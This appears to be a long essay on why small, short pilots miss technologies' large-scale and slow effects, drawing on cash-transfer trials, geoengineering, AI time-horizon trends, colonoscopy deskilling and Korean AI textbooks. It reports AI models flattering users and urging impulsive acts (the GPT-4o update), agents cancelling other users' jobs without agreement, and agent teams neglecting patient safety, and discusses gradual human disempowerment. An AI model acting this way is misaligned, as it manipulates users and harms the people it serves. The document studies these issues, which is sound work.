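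The council could borrow this method if enough other towns joined in. Forty towns might draw lots to run none, a quarter, half or all of their routes without drivers, and a researcher could then check whether drivers' pay fell faster where more routes had switched. The study would need many towns because it compares whole towns, however many passengers each has. The towns would also have to be far enough apart that drivers who lost their jobs in one couldn't easily commute to work in another.

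### Willing sites and careful delivery

The first sites to volunteer for a pilot tend to be unusual. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) measures how much this matters, using 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme run by the American company Opower. The trials covered 8.6 million households. Predictions based on detailed data from the first ten sites substantially overestimated the savings at the next 101. Utilities in areas with many environmentalists had signed up early, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities had also started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save.

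Each of those ten trials was sound, and the scheme worked in all of them. Repeating a pilot therefore offers little protection against a misleading result if the same sort of place keeps volunteering. The first towns to want driverless buses will probably have wide roads, mild winters and a council that already likes the idea. The first firms to hand their accounts to AI will be those with orderly records.

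A different organisation may also take over a programme when it grows. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for extra primary school teachers on temporary contracts. Earlier trials in several countries had shown that such teachers, whose jobs depended on doing well, could improve children's learning at low cost. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether they would also do so when a government ran the programme. They chose 192 state schools from all eight provinces and randomly divided them into three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teachers. The charity World Vision hired and managed a teacher for each school in the second group, and the education ministry did so on the same terms in the third.

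Pupils' test scores rose by 0.18 of a standard deviation in the schools where the charity was in charge, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Scores did not rise where the ministry was in charge. The ministry had hired similar people, so teacher quality explains little of the difference. It paid the teachers later, and the longer the delays, the less the pupils improved. It also made fewer monitoring visits, though the visits had no clear link with test scores.

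Politics probably mattered too. Four months after the experiment began, long before it had produced any results, outside pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union fought the plan and demanded permanent jobs at union wages for everyone hired. A teacher who expects to become a civil servant whatever happens has less reason to worry about her contract. The campaign did not formally cover the teachers in the experiment, but Bold and colleagues find signs that it weakened their incentive anyway, though only in the schools the ministry ran.

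The charity and the ministry each ran 64 schools, so size alone can't explain why one did better. The difference was the employer, which changed how much was at stake for the union. A union has little reason to organise against 64 temporary teachers, but 18,000 threaten the profession. Similarly, a union that would take a polite interest in an AI tutor in a dozen classrooms would strike over one in every school, and the terms of the settlement would then shape the tutor that schools get.

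The researchers also varied the contracts, and found the largest gain, 0.4 of a standard deviation, in schools where teachers earned the higher of two salaries and parents were trained to supervise them. Few schools had this combination, so the figure is rough. The government left the combination out of the national scheme. A pilot can therefore succeed with one design while the country adopts another under the same name.

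### Wanting something because others have it

In the job-search example, each person wants the tool, but the group as a whole gains nothing from it. People can also want a product for themselves while wishing it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

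They first asked users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average answer was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When they asked for the price if the other participants at the same university were also being paid to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since an app is worth less with fewer friends on it. Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of all the participating students, including the respondent's own. On average, users would themselves pay $24 to have this done for four weeks on TikTok, and $6 on Instagram.

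The researchers explain the reversal with a little algebra. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of life to a student who uses the app when a share *X* of other students do, and *u*(0, *X*) its value to her if she doesn't. In dollars, the first and last answers for TikTok are

$$u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55, \qquad u(1,X) - u(0,0) = -24$$

Subtracting one from the other gives *u*(0, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = −79. Being the only person without TikTok is about $79 worse, over four weeks, than living where nobody has it. Much of the $55 that a student demands for giving up the app is compensation for being left out. When the researchers asked users who wanted the platform gone why they stayed on it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

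An experiment on individuals can measure only the first of these quantities. Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave, but almost all of those users' friends stayed, so their experience was the same as that of the student who quits alone. Their answers could not show what they would think of a town where everybody had left Facebook.

The exact amounts may be unreliable. Only 57 per cent of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation was also to go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. But those who thought it more likely were more eager for it. A general dislike of technology companies or phones doesn't seem to explain the result, since students still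 valued navigation apps highly when asked about switching them off for everyone.

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), 60 per cent of TikTok users attached a negative value to having it on their campus for four weeks, yet only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a month's break appeals to people who would not want to lose the app for good. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid something for a campus-wide break.

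AI tools for schoolchildren may work the same way. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The parents considered several cases, in which 20 to 80 per cent of other teenagers were using AI. The average offer rose by more than 60 per cent from the lowest share to the highest, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Parental Peer Pressure to Adopt AI May Harm Students* (2025). The subscription was the same each time, so the extra money was for keeping up with other teenagers. The researchers told some of the parents about a field experiment, described by Chicago Booth, in which students who had learned with a chatbot later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on quantitative reasoning when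 they worked without it. If a school tried the tool with one class and then asked parents whether to keep it, they could say yes enthusiastically even if they would prefer that no class had it.

### Many agents at once

AI systems also affect one another once many people use software agents in the same places. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 situations in which a group of users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a spending limit on a takeaway order. A current model could easily handle any one of the requests. The researchers compared a single agent serving the whole group with a team of agents, one for each user.

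In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each asked an agent to get a list of jobs done overnight, on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. When a single agent running Claude Opus 5 served everyone, it achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of agents that ran the same model and could message one another achieved 30 per cent. Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, two-thirds of the agents in teams of four took some action during the night, compared with a tenth in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were more forceful, cancelling or cutting back other people's jobs four to seven times a night without agreement. A laboratory that gave an agent to one researcher for a month would have seen neither problem, because her colleagues would still have shared the budget in person.

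Problems of this kind can be simple to fix once someone has found them. In the clinic, where up to 52 patients' agents competed for a full calendar, teams running Opus 5 dealt properly with 70.5 per cent of urgent cases. Many of the agents had booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move somebody's routine appointment. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent serving everyone. But a clinic can do this only if it can instruct every patient's agent, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared spaces that arise on their own may have nobody in charge. They also designed the situations to make users' wishes conflict, so one can infer little from the failure rates about how often such conflicts happen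 in ordinary life.

Agents that work for the same employer towards the same goal can also fail together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with the data supplied, and the researchers wanted to see which goal the models would give up. They gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

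The teams sacrificed more patients than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger they noticed, because it lay outside their assigned part. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The teams matched the single agent when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first.

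Nobody could have predicted the size of the gap by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, so the figures may differ for other developers' models.

Scale effects are easier to test in advance among AI agents than among people, because a developer can run fifty agents in a simulated clinic before a single patient has one. These simulations take a lot of computation. One pass through 74 of the situations in *Worse Together*, with teams running Opus 5, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The simulations also leave out the people who would deal with the agents. Only a real clinic would show whether patients learn which words get them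 a same-day appointment, or whether receptionists leave because they dislike arguing with software.

### Tests that amount to adoption

The only adequate test of some technologies may be to use them at full scale. For example, some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms fine droplets that reflect sunlight. In *A Test for Geoengineering?*, Robock, Bunzl and colleagues (2010) argued that nobody could test this in the atmosphere without doing it at full scale.

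They gave two main reasons. The first is that the amount of sulphur the scheme needs depends on how large the droplets grow. In a working scheme, new sulphur would keep entering an existing cloud, and much of it would join droplets already there. Those droplets would become heavier, fall sooner and reflect less light for their weight. Researchers would need such a cloud to observe this, and winds would carry it around the world. The second reason is that temperature and rainfall vary so much from year to year that the effect of a modest dose could not be distinguished from normal variation. A detectable response would take a large dose kept up for about a decade, which would impose most of the risks the test was meant to assess, including the risk of disrupting rainfall and harvests for a great many people.

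Robock and his colleagues granted that engineers could test droplet production on a small scale. Others think much more is possible. *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) used a climate model to argue that a dose well below full scale could yield useful results within a decade. Researchers would raise and lower the dose on a known schedule and look for a climate response with the same rhythm, which is easier to pick out from the noise than a steady change. Volcanic eruptions also provide evidence. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for a year or so. But an eruption is a single burst, so it shows little about how droplets behave in a cloud that people keep replenishing. These methods reduce the part of the problem that can't be tested in advance,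 but they don't eliminate it. Even the smaller dose would affect everyone, including countries that had refused to take part.

A small trial can contain many of AI's effects. A developer can study a team of careless AI agents in a laboratory, and a government can study displacement among job seekers town by town, provided people mostly look for work close to home. In France, only 17 per cent of the graduates who found a job had to move for it.

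Translators' pay is closer to Robock's case. Translators compete for the same clients wherever they live, so if every firm in one town switched to AI translation, rates would barely change. The town's firms might even prosper by undercutting firms elsewhere, like the first 1,000 people with the job-search tool, and the pilot would look like a success. Small pilots can also miss the effects of failures with a common cause. If most hospitals depend on the same model, one fault can reach all of them on the same day, and a trial in three hospitals can't show how a health service copes when there is no unaffected hospital to take the patients. The experience of living without a job also depends on how many other people have one. A town could pay all its residents to stop working for five years, but they would still have relatives with careers and would know that the rest of the country was paying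 for the experiment.

The replies to Robock partly apply here too. Occupations that AI has already changed are roughly equivalent to Pinatubo because they show what happens to one trade while the others continue as before. A government could also introduce a technology region by region, in random order, and watch whether wages and prices changed in response. This would work badly if the harm began only above some threshold of use, because every region below it would look safe. It would also require firms in the early regions not to sell to customers in the late ones, and most AI services can reach the whole country on the day they launch.

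## Effects that appear only after the trial has ended

Suppose the forty towns do draw lots for driverless buses and report their results after three years. Some effects will take longer than that to appear. A driver who lost his job at 52 may be getting by on short contracts, but nobody can yet say what kind of retirement he will have. People also act differently when they know a trial will end. A family that would otherwise have sold its car may have kept it in case the council ends the night service along with the trial. The technology can also change before the results are in. The manufacturer may have rewritten the software so often that the results describe a product it no longer sells.

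The best evidence on how an end date affects a trial comes from experiments that gave people money for a limited time. These experiments also come closest to showing what life would be like with less need to work.

### The same money with different end dates

In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 195 villages in rural Kenya, with a lottery deciding the terms. In 44 villages each adult would get $0.75 a day for twelve years, enough for basic needs. In 80 villages they would get the same amount for two years, and in 71 a lump sum of about $500, roughly the value of the two years of payments. Another 100 villages got nothing.

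Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared the villages at the end of 2019, when the two-year payments were nearly over. By then people in all three groups had received about the same amount of money, so any difference between the twelve-year and two-year villages had to come from what people expected to receive later.

The twelve-year villages had 25 per cent more non-farm businesses than the villages without payments, and local enterprises together earned just over 50 per cent more after costs. The two-year villages gained noticeably less, while the lump-sum villages did at least as well as the twelve-year ones. No group worked less overall, but people spent fewer hours on farm work for wages and more on their own businesses.

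Banerjee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the large upfront cost of starting a business. Someone with two years of payments can save enough to open a shop, but by the time she opens, the payments she would have used to expand are about to stop. Someone with ten more years of payments to come has a better reason to save, and people in the twelve-year villages joined savings clubs far more often than the others. Those on two-year payments bought more household goods instead. A government that tested a permanent basic income for two years would probably have underestimated how many businesses the permanent income would create.

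The difference between the two-year and twelve-year groups is less certain than the difference between either group and the villages without payments, because the experiment was too small to compare the two paid groups precisely. The twelve-year payments also end eventually. The researchers chose that length because they thought it would "feel like forever" in the early years, but it may not feel that way to recipients by year ten.

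American researchers in the 1970s worried that people would stop working if they were guaranteed an income. Their largest experiment, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled 4,800 families from 1970 and guaranteed about half of them a minimum income of up to $25,900 a year (in 2013 prices) for three or five years. For each extra dollar a family earned, the payment shrank by 50 to 80 cents. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) reports that adults with the guarantee worked about 12 per cent fewer hours while it lasted.

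The original analysts found that men and women in two-parent families cut their work significantly more under the five-year guarantee than under the three-year one. But about 60 per cent of the households were also in a job-training experiment, and Stephens (2007), in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences*, points out that the analysts made strong assumptions about how training affected them. Some of the apparent effect of the longer guarantee could therefore come from those assumptions. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, also report that Seattle families with and without the guarantee differed from the start by more than chance should allow. In Denver, where random assignment seems to have worked, they estimate that women in two-parent families worked 21 to 22 per cent less.

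Partway through the experiment, officials told about 150 Denver families that their guarantee would last twenty years. This could have been the best test of a nearly permanent income in a rich country, but the group was small and the payments stopped long before the twenty years were up. In their *Online Appendix* (2025), Price and Song note that these families differed little from the rest. Perhaps the length of the guarantee mattered less than the Kenyan results suggest, or perhaps the families rightly doubted the promise.

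### How an end date distorts behaviour

A trial's end date can make people react less than they would to a permanent change. A 30-year-old who expects to work until she is 65 would receive $420,000 over those years from a permanent payment of $1,000 a month, but only $36,000 from a three-year trial. Spread over her working life, the smaller sum is about $1,030 a year, which is too little to justify leaving a profession. She will also need her job in year four, so she has good reason to keep it and stay in practice.

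An end date can also make people react more strongly than they would to a permanent scheme. While the Seattle and Denver guarantee lasted, a mother who took a month off lost only 20 to 50 per cent of her pay, because the scheme made up the rest. If she wanted time at home at some point in her life, she had a reason to take it before the guarantee ended. Nobody can tell from the 12 per cent fall in hours which of the two distortions was larger.

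The OpenResearch study avoided the second distortion because its payments did not shrink as people earned more. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payment lowered recipients' income from other sources by about $2,000 a year. Recipients worked moderately less and did not seem to replace the lost work with other productive activities. Their well-being was higher than the comparison group's in the first year, then fell to the same level.

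A one-year pilot would have recorded the rise in well-being and missed the fall. It is less clear whether a permanent income would lead to the same fall. People may have got used to the money, as research on affective forecasting would predict, or they may already have been thinking about when it would stop. The first explanation seems more likely, because the gain disappeared well before the payments ended. A second group receiving payments for twelve years, as in Kenya, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

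The Canadian experiment in Manitoba had more positive results. Riddell and Riddell recovered paper records that nobody had analysed and found that families with a guaranteed income reported more happiness and more satisfaction with their marriages. Women's satisfaction with how their household divided tasks was 27 per cent higher. The experimenters of the 1970s had focused so much on hours of work that for decades hardly anyone knew whether the participants had liked the arrangement.

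All these people made their plans knowing they would soon have to earn a living again, except the Kenyans on twelve-year payments, and even they knew when the payments would end. A teenager in Denver still had to choose a trade, and nobody had to decide what to teach children who might never need a job. Finite payments can show what people do with a few easier years, and the Kenyan comparison gives some idea of how their behaviour changes when the payments last longer, but neither can show how people would live if they no longer expected to have to earn a living.

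### Effects that took decades

In the two years after the guaranteed-income payments in Seattle and Denver ended, the adults who had received them worked and earned about as much as those who had not. Anyone who stopped measuring then would have concluded that the effects were over. Price and Song used government records to follow the same people for four decades and found that recipients earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the others. Most of the difference came between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that recipients retired earlier. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to get them. Price and Song found no significant effect on their children's earnings.

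Price and Song considered several explanations for the delay but could not tell which was right. Families may have saved part of the money and used it to stop work sooner. Time out of work may also have held back their careers or given them a taste for leisure. Without knowing the cause, Price and Song could not say whether the families were better or worse off. The exact figure also depends partly on Seattle, where the lottery was doubtful. But if even half of the estimated effect is real, people who took part at 25 were still affected at 55, which no survey in the 1970s could have detected.

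Effects can also disappear. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, resurveyed the Kenyan villages a few months after the main survey, during both the pandemic and the lean season before the harvest. People who received payments had by then lost the extra income from their new businesses, but they were somewhat less likely than other villagers to be hungry, ill or depressed. Evaluators would have recommended basic income as a way to create businesses at the end of 2019, but as a form of insurance by mid-2020.

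### Many steps that each look acceptable

Price and Song could detect a delayed effect because the lottery had left them a comparison group. But AI may have slow effects that a whole society undergoes at once and that no single trial contains. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human influence over society could erode in this way until people could no longer regain it.

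One argument starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and stories need people to make them up and pass them on. If AI takes over these roles one at a time because it fills them better or more cheaply, firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that don't. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to keep them content, even if every law and election stays in place. These losses of human influence also reinforce one another. Companies that hardly need employees can spend their profits on influencing laws and opinion, which makes it harder for voters to change course. This could all happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

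Trials offer little protection against such a process, because each one covers a single step. Suppose a council hands thirty tasks to software over twenty years, starting with bus timetables and ending with the budget, and tests each change for six months. Each change noticeably improves a service but also reduces residents' influence over the council by 3 per cent, too little for a survey to detect, so the council reasonably adopts it. After all thirty, residents have 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent, of their original influence, and nobody has asked them whether the better services were worth the loss. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the benefit of a step is easy to see at once and the harm matters only in total.

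People might notice and object. Voters could reserve some decisions for themselves, and governments could tax firms that employ nobody and share out the proceeds. This would work if they acted while they still had most of their influence, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want research, data collection, regulation and international agreements to begin early. AI systems that faithfully served their users could also help, since a good adviser would warn a client who was giving up too much. But the client might ignore the warning for fear of falling behind competitors, just as parents will pay more for an AI subscription when other teenagers have one.

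*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The assumption is open to doubt. Mass layoffs, for instance, could lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in investment, any of which might stop the process halfway. This makes that loss of influence less certain, but it should not reassure trial designers much, because the crisis that interrupted progress would itself be an effect the trials had missed.

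The argument remains mostly conceptual, and successful pilots could neither confirm nor refute it. Testing it would require measuring influence directly over decades, for example by recording how often a council follows residents' stated wishes when they conflict with the software's advice.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a trial that lasts *T* months, they would therefore grow by a factor of

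$$2^{T/3.6}$$

A three-year trial is long enough for ten doublings, or growth by a factor of 1,024. The table applies the same rate to other trials.

| Trial | Length | Doublings | Time horizon grows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless bus pilot | 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Shorter Kenyan payments | 2 years | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| OpenResearch payments | 3 years | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Longer Seattle–Denver guarantee | 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000-fold |

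Over the twelve years of the Kenyan payments, the calculation gives forty doublings, or a trillionfold increase, which mostly shows that it is foolish to extend the trend that far. The recent rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A change of 10 per cent either way would still put growth over three years between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

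Nobody knows whether the pace will last. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that this looked much too low, because the best estimate had already risen from about five hours to about twelve. By November, METR's estimates for public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to the original guess, though the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. The designer of a three-year trial would have to forecast much further ahead.

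Ten doublings of AI's time horizon do not imply that AI will be a thousand times as useful, or will have changed daily life a thousand times as much. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. A tenfold increase can also be harder to achieve at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

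Progress is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that time horizons estimated from benchmarks, at an 80 per cent success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal research work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest. Many of the changes people would notice in a trial depend on messy work of this kind.

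Even much slower progress would complicate a trial. If horizons on everyday work doubled only once a year, they would still grow eightfold in three years. Researchers could keep the original version of the software throughout and get clear results about a product that few people would still want to buy. If they installed each new version as it came out, they would struggle to tell which one had pleased or annoyed the participants. Analysis also takes time. Banerjee and colleagues finished their main survey in January 2020 and published the comparison in September 2023, a gap of 44 months, or about twelve doublings at the present rate.

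Findings about a product go out of date faster than findings about people. If residents spend six months with an AI tutor for their children, their opinion of how well it explains fractions may be useless a year later. What the Kenyan villagers did with a secure income had little to do with software, so it would be just as informative even if AI's time horizon had doubled ten times since. The council could use this difference when it decides what to measure. Whether residents feel safe on a bus with no staff aboard is a finding about people, so it may hold through several versions of the driving system, provided that new versions only drive better. If a later version also decides where the buses go, the council will need to ask residents again.

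### Early signs, long follow-up and open-ended trials

Researchers who cannot wait for a slow effect can look for an early sign of it. The Seattle and Denver experiment shows how hard it is to choose one. Earnings in the two years after the payments were an obvious candidate, but they did not predict the fall decades later. The experimenters also asked about 1,700 men and 3,000 women what they thought about work. Price and Song's appendix shows almost no difference between the answers of people with and without the guarantee. In the one clear exception, men with the guarantee were slightly more likely to agree that a man who chooses not to work full-time loses his family's respect, which is the opposite of what the later fall in earnings would suggest. With sixteen questions, that difference could be chance.

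An early sign is trustworthy only if someone has already seen it predict the later outcome, and nobody has seen that for a new way of life. The council could still record things that would have to change before a slow harm occurs. If it fears that residents will lose influence, it can count the councillors who can still explain the budget without the software. A drop in that number would not prove that residents had lost influence, but it would be a reason to investigate.

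Following the participants for decades is more reliable and costs little if the organisers prepare for it. Those in Seattle and Denver did not, and no data set with the participants' names seems to have survived. Price and Song had to match birthdays and family relationships to birth records, and could identify only about half of the people in families with more than one child. People also drop out. The New Jersey income experiment began with 1,216 people receiving the guarantee and ended four years later with 983, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). In Kenya, where the researchers gave every adult in the surveyed households a mobile phone to help them keep in touch, 97 per cent of households answered the follow-up survey. A council could ask drivers and passengers at the outset for permission to consult their tax and health records for the next thirty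 years. The answers would come too late for the original decision, but the council could use them to see which drivers needed help and to warn the next town.

A council could also run a trial with no formal end. It might add a few driverless routes each year, always with the latest software, keep drivers on a few others for comparison, and review the arrangement every two years. In 2030 it could compare routes that switched in 2027 with routes that switched in 2029. If both ran the same software by then, any difference would probably reflect how long passengers had been using the service. The council could learn more about the software by comparing the first year of the 2027 routes with the first year of the 2029 routes.

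Removing the closing date doesn't fully solve the problem, because a family that expects a review every two years may still keep its car. For the family to behave as it would under a permanent service, the council would have to promise the night buses for ten or twelve years and be believed. It might have to put the money in trust, since people who remember promises like the one in Denver will be sceptical. But the more firmly the council commits to the buses, the less free it is to withdraw them in year three if something goes wrong.

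## What it takes to go back

Suppose the council votes in year three to withdraw the driverless night buses. It can stop the software in an afternoon, but bringing back the old service will take much longer.

A society may also keep its old arrangement in full working order but be unable to stop the new one, because the new one is software that anyone can copy.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew within days

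On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release was complete by Friday the 25th. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

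OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial users had reacted well. The trial was misleading because the model flattered the users who were judging it. OpenAI limited the harm by quickly reversing the update.

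Several things made the reversal easy. OpenAI still had the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. The fault became clear within two days, before anyone had time to lose a skill or build a business around the flattering model. OpenAI could also carry out the reversal itself, without anyone else's consent. But the rollback restored only the software, so it would not have helped a user who had resigned from a job that weekend on the model's encouragement to get the job back.

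### Skills that fade with disuse

People can return to an old way of working only if somebody can still do the work that way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They were in a trial in which the date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it.

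Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less when it was off.

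There are other possible explanations, because the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The centres then did almost twice as many examinations, on a somewhat different mix of patients. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance. However, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

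In a Norwegian trial, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a quicker but less well-tested measure than the Polish one.

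| Found a polyp of 5 mm or more (per cent) | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may wear off once doctors stop using the software. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill.

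The wider evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Both groups of doctors had also learned to work without the software before they got it. A doctor who trains with the software from the start has no earlier skill to recover, and there may be nobody to teach her once her older colleagues retire.

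### Users who would not let a model go

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o itself than to withdraw the flattering update. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing and reports that some subscribers had grown "genuinely attached" to it.

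On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. By then it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. It reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that is a share of all users, it understates how attached people were to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

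The company controlled the model throughout and had a replacement ready, so users' feelings were the main obstacle. They had used the flattering update for a few days, but they had used GPT-4o since May 2024. Their attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months, and most users seem to have accepted it after more time and a more acceptable substitute. Time and a substitute may not help as much when someone treats a model as a confidant. If the council gave isolated residents an AI companion for a two-year trial, it could end the contract on schedule, but some of them would experience that as a bereavement.

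### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korean schools began using AI textbooks in the first semester of 2025 for English, maths and, in older classes, computer science. The books were meant to adapt lessons to each pupil. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government had intended to make them compulsory nationwide, but let each school choose after teachers and parents objected. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) puts adoption at about 30 per cent of schools. On 4 August, after Yoon had lost office, the National Assembly passed a law stripping the books of their status as textbooks, which removed the basis for funding schools' subscriptions. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* reports that adoption fell from 37 per cent of schools to under 20 per cent.

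By then, the government had allocated at least 533 billion won (about $385 million) in 2024 alone, and companies had invested an estimated 800 billion won, expecting the books to be compulsory. Fourteen publishers took turns protesting outside the Assembly, and several had already sued the education ministry. The Assembly had passed a similar law a year earlier, but the acting president had vetoed it.

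The dispute continued in 2026. In July a Seoul court dismissed two publishers' suit against the decision to let schools choose, and the publishers were considering an appeal, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). In November, 박's *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (2026) reported that companies were struggling to recover their investment and had cut developers' jobs. Two education companies had reduced research spending by 37 and 66 per cent, although their sales and profits had risen.

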